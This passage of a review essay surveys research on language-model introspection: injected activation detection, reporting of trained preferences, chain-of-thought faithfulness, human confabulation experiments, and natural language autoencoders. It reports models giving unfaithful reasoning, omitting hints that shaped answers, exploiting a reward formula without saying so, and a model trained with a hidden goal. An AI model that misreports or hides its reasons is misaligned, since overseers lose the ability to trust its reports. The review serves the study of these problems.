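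Zou and colleagues then found two groups of attention heads responsible, the units that carry out attention within each layer. A set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which word it names. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they would have had for an injection at one word, and the router heads the outputs for an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. When the researchers set the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the location.

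Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the report isn't just a translation of the disturbance, since the location alone isn't enough to produce the report. That seems right, but models also use separate stages of processing to answer questions about the world. Lindsey mentions an earlier case study in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows a name seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. The presence of two stages doesn't show that either one represents the model's own state as such, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense.

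The disagreement is partly about what counts as detecting a change. All sides accept that a change in some models' activations can cause a correct report of a change, through a process that someone reading only the text can't follow. It also matters how wide a range of changes the detector covers and how much a model must be able to do to have one.

### Noise and easily found traces

Zou and colleagues argue that their models don't detect just any anomaly, because the models failed when the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to them. When there was no disturbance, none of the models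 reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most of them reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time, though Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did less well.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, also used random vectors alongside concepts. They adapted a test by Hahami and colleagues, who had found that injections can bias models towards answering yes and therefore asked where the injection was, rather than whether there was one. The model reads nine numbered sentences and must say which one received the injection, so chance accuracy is 11.1%.

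The results for meaningless disturbances differ a great deal:

| Study | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Random vectors, longer than most of the concept vectors | Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of 100 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Random vectors as long as the concept vectors | Probability of a yes rose by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concepts |
| Zou and colleagues | Random vector at one of ten words | Models found the word in 0% to 7% of trials |
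| Rubin and colleagues | Random vector throughout one of nine sentences, at layer 6 | OLMo 3 32B found the sentence in 32.6% of trials, compared with 42.8% for concepts |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Gaussian noise at the highest strength | Most models said yes at least 95.9% of the time |

Some of this variation probably comes from the methods. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, then tested random vectors at the same setting, which may have put the random vectors at a disadvantage. The results suggest that models are more sensitive to directions that mean something to them, but can also detect other kinds of disturbance if they are large enough. This doesn't fit a mechanism that simply detects anything unusual, or one that responds only to concepts. Even among concepts, the size of the disturbance doesn't fully explain how well models locate it.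 In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the concepts that models located best differed from the others more in how well the gate heads were aligned to read the change than in how much the input to those heads changed.

Rubin and colleagues mainly examine how hard such tasks are. They injected a vector four times the typical length of an activation right after the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, and trained a simple probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where the model had to answer. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was at chance, so the activations already contained the information that the model could not yet report. By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

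Even untrained networks carry a faint trace of an injected vector. When the vector was eight times the typical length, a probe found the altered sentence in networks with random weights 31.5% of the time. After 256 more tokens of unrelated text, it found the sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% when there was no injection. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones whatever the weights are, so a large enough disturbance leaves a trace in the tokens that follow.

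To locate an injection, a model may only have to learn to read a trace that its design produces automatically. The experiment doesn't prove that OLMo uses the same trace as the probe, but it does make success at locating injections weak evidence for any wider ability. Similarly, someone who can tell which of her fingers you pinched has access to a fact about herself, but we wouldn't expect her to be a better judge of her own motives.

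The model's success also depended heavily on experimental details. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6, the model found the right sentence in only 37.7% of trials. A single failure therefore isn't much evidence that a model lacks the ability. Training can improve performance. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model specifically to detect steering, and it succeeded 95.5% of the time without false alarms. But a mechanism that training installed for one task is little evidence of what models can do in general.

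### A concept in mind is not a belief

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a model has second-order beliefs. The researchers inject a concept, and a concept by itself isn't true or false. Adding "bread" to a model's activations doesn't make the model believe anything about bread, such as that it contains flour. If the model correctly reports that it is thinking about bread, it knows what is on its mind, as a person may know that a tune is running through her head, but it hasn't reported a belief. Lindsey mentions that future experiments might inject representations of whole statements.

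Such an experiment would be harder to interpret than it sounds, because a system could know what it believes without being able to notice that its internal states have been altered, or the reverse. Suppose researchers could alter a model's activations so that it took Paris to be in Spain. Asked what it believes, the model could follow Byrne's rule, consider where Paris is, and answer that it believes Paris is in Spain. It would be right about its own belief without having noticed the change. If the model instead detected the change but guessed that it was about apples, it would be right that something had happened to it and still not know what it believed about Paris.

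To detect its false belief about Paris, the model would have to notice that the belief conflicts with others or lacks the usual support. The disowned answers in Lindsey's third experiment come closest to this, because the model checks a word against a trace of its earlier state. But a readiness to say "bread" isn't a belief, and when the check went wrong, the model gave a reason for its answer that was unrelated to the real cause.

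## Whether language models know why they believe what they do

The LessWrong commenter wanted a system to understand why it has a belief and to use that knowledge when deciding what to do. A system could fail this test even if it always knew what it believed. Most adults, for example, know they believe that seven times eight is 56, but few could tell you what made them believe it.

### Adding 36 and 59

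Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers when it answers at once. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this work, the model does two calculations in parallel. For 36 + 59, they go roughly as follows:

1. One path uses only the approximate sizes of the numbers and puts the sum somewhere near 92.
2. The other path uses the last digits. A 6 and a 9 give a sum that ends in 5.
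3. The model combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The second path works like a memorised table, which the model also uses outside arithmetic exercises. For example, volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 should date from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995, which shows that it relies on the table.

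When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one in the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The explanation correctly mentions the 6 and the 9, and it would convince anyone who doubted that the answer was 95. It gives a good reason to believe the answer, but not the reason the model had. The difference matters when the model makes mistakes. If its estimate of the sum were too far off, it should still get the last digit right but be wrong by ten, answering 85 or 105. A model that knew how it added could watch for such errors.

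### Reporting the weights behind a choice

For sums, a model can copy a ready-made explanation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that no existing text explained. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the flat with the higher score:

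score = sum of (weight × attribute value) over the five attributes

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, the flats are otherwise equal, and each value lies between 0 and 1. A flat with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models saw 50 such choices for each character, but never the weights.

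The researchers then estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices. They asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute, so it couldn't work out the answer from those choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

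A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the weights. After the researchers trained the models further to give correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for new characters whose tastes the models had to supply themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

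They don't claim that the models looked inward. Learning to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have made the models tend to state those weights. Or a model may have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, the way it might learn about a character from a novel, and used this belief both to choose for him and to describe his taste. Its report would be right and have the same cause as its choice, but the belief behind it would be about Macbeth, not about the model.

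### Whether the choice and the report share a cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that shared cause. They call a report *faithful* if it matches what the model does, and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They count a report as introspection only if it is both.

They repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models, training small sets of additional weights called adapters. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose long before it could report accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately.

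The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. In the later version of Qwen3-32B, the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier than in the early version. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough in the network. If so, the early version of Qwen3-32B could use its preference to make choices but not to describe it, much as a model can normally use its line count only to insert line breaks.

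To test for grounding, they made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for a new character, but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the patterns matched, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

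This is good evidence that some reports depend on what produces the choices. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't use them to judge a single model. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account through an unrelated process. A high score doesn't establish second-order belief either, because we would also expect a high score if both tasks drew on a belief about the character.

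### Stated reasons and revealed ones

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models on the priorities they already had. In one version, a model was given two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It had to pick the one that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

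From 400 problems, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model of the choices. It gives each attribute a weight and codes the levels as −1, 0 and 1, so that

contribution = weight × (level for drug A − level for drug B)

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If A has high efficacy and B low, efficacy contributes 2 × 2 = 4 in favour of A. If A has medium safety and B high, safety contributes 1.5 in favour of B. If A and B don't differ in any other way, the prediction is A, and efficacy drives the choice.

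On new problems, across three subjects and eight versions of four language models, the statistical model predicted 80.4% of the choices. But the language models named the driver only 61.0% of the time. They weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named the irrelevant one in at most 0.3% of cases.

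Part of the gap comes from cases in which two attributes contribute almost equally, so it hardly matters which one the language model names. In the quarter of cases where the driver's lead over the next attribute was narrowest, the language model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where the lead was widest. The statistical model could also be wrong about the driver, so the researchers removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and removing the attribute the language model had named changed it in 36.0%. The statistical model therefore identified what mattered more often than the language model did, though not always.

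Freedman and Toni also asked a fresh run of each model to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The attribute with the highest score was the driver 61.3% of the time. So in this experiment, models that named a reason along with their choice were not clearly better at identifying the driver than models that assessed the same problem afresh.

### Reasons that a model writes down

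Models that reason in writing have another way to know their reasons. If a model writes that 6 + 9 = 15, carries the 1 and uses these steps to reach 95, the schoolbook explanation becomes true. When asked how it got the answer, the model can reread its working. If the written steps determine the answer, they can serve as a record of reasons like the one in Doyle's program.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states this condition in terms of paths. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written steps:

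prompt → written reasoning → answer

When a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, the prompt also influences the answer in a way that bypasses the written steps. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer but the written steps never mention it, the steps leave out part of the explanation.

Anthropic found that Claude's stated reasoning only sometimes matches how it reached its answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

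Models can mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young searched for keywords, so the figures measure how often the models mentioned the hint, not how often they recognised its influence. Still, a user who reads only the answer will often not learn about a hint that appears in the reasoning.

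How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend even more on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The low rate for helpful hints may be less serious than it looks, because a helpful hint points to an answer the model might have reached anyway, so leaving it out isn't always a misstatement. Experiments on written reasoning also usually test whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, while Plunkett and colleagues tested whether it can report one when asked.

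### How well people know their own reasons

People have similar trouble. In *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

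In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", were meant to make a particular answer more likely later, such as "Tide" when the students were asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled how often the students gave that answer, from 10% to 20%. A student who said "Tide" might explain that it was the best-known detergent or that his mother used it. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer.

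Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. People then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and making it a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So even those who correctly mentioned Maier's hint may have been guessing at a plausible cause.

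In a 2005 experiment on what is now called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% if later claims to have noticed are included. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Claude did better when Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into its response, normally calling the word an accident, though an unrelated word is easier to disown than a similar face.

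These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken, although most of their own guesses about what would influence people were wrong too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking experiment tests knowledge of what caused a decision process, not of the process itself. A shopper might be right that she chose the last pair because it seemed softer, and wrong only about why it seemed softer. The distinction is fair, but it is a weaker defense of self-knowledge in cases of choice blindness, where people give reasons for a choice they never made.

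### Which beliefs need known reasons

If understanding required people to know why they hold each of their beliefs, they would often fail the test. One reply is that this requirement is too strong. The shopper who can't explain her choice of stockings still understands what stockings are and what makes one pair better than another. Someone who has forgotten where she learned that whales are mammals may still understand whales.

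The other reply is to limit the requirement to beliefs that a thinker has reason to examine, such as those she reached by deliberate reasoning or those on which something important depends. An engineer who concludes that a bridge is safe should know which load figures she relied on, because she will have to redo the calculation if one of them is wrong. She needn't know why she prefers tea to coffee. Under this version, a thinker must know the grounds of a belief but not everything that caused it, and most people can do this for many of their beliefs.

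The second reply keeps the most useful part of the commenter's demand, the ability to correct oneself, but makes the demand closer to Burge's condition for critical reasoning than to a condition for understanding anything at all. The engineer needs to know her grounds to reason carefully about the bridge, but it doesn't follow that someone who has forgotten them no longer understands how bridges work.

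A language model can meet the limited requirement when its written reasoning produces the answer and it can go back and correct a step. It is less clear what models can do with reasons they haven't written down, because most experiments test what models report about those reasons, not how they use them. Suppose researchers told the model that had learned to choose for Macbeth that the data showing he likes high ceilings was faulty. A model that could use its knowledge of the weights should stop counting ceiling height and leave the other four weights unchanged.

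### Reading a model's reasons from outside

Researchers can sometimes find a reason that the model doesn't give. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model they study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train both to reduce

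error = average of (distance between the original and the reconstructed activation)²

By this measure, a description is good if it contains the information needed to reconstruct the activations. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this account.

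The researchers now knew something about why Claude had answered 491, but this gave Claude no new knowledge, because the model under study doesn't receive the descriptions. Similarly, a brain scan may show a neurologist why a patient struggles to find words while the patient has no idea. The neurologist could tell the patient, and researchers could give the model a description. If the model understood the description and used it to check its answers, it would meet the commenter's demand. This wouldn't be introspection in the sense that requires privileged access, but the commenter didn't ask for that.

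### Whose knowledge a description contains

All this depends on whether the descriptions are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often include false claims about the text the model has read, such as naming a king the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. We can check claims about the text by reading it, but we can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

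A true description might also contain nothing we couldn't have learned from the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on models with 8 billion parameters. In a typical test, the target model reads about a country and the verbaliser has to name its currency from the target's activations. Averaged over six such tasks, LIT was right 64% of the time with Llama and 61% with Ministral. Given only the text and the question, the same models were right 64% and 68% of the time, and Patchscopes did worse.

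Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts the verbaliser had never encountered, about invented people and their invented countries and foods. Neither method recovered any of these facts. When they reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser knew the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact. Since the target didn't know these facts, the verbaliser must have been using its own knowledge.

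They didn't test natural language autoencoders, which are instead trained to produce descriptions from which the activation can be recovered. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full text would probably also do well on their tests of whether the descriptions are informative. Editing the descriptions gave them better evidence. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. So the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice, although the formula was also visible in the prompt.

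A hidden goal is a harder test, because it needn't appear in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have one. The goal led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the data used to instil the goal, an automated investigator that could read the autoencoder's descriptions identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for one that had other tools but not the descriptions. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on generic text, so it didn't learn about the goal from that text. But a verbaliser that starts as a copy of its target may start with the target's knowledge, so a stricter test would use one that never had the goal.
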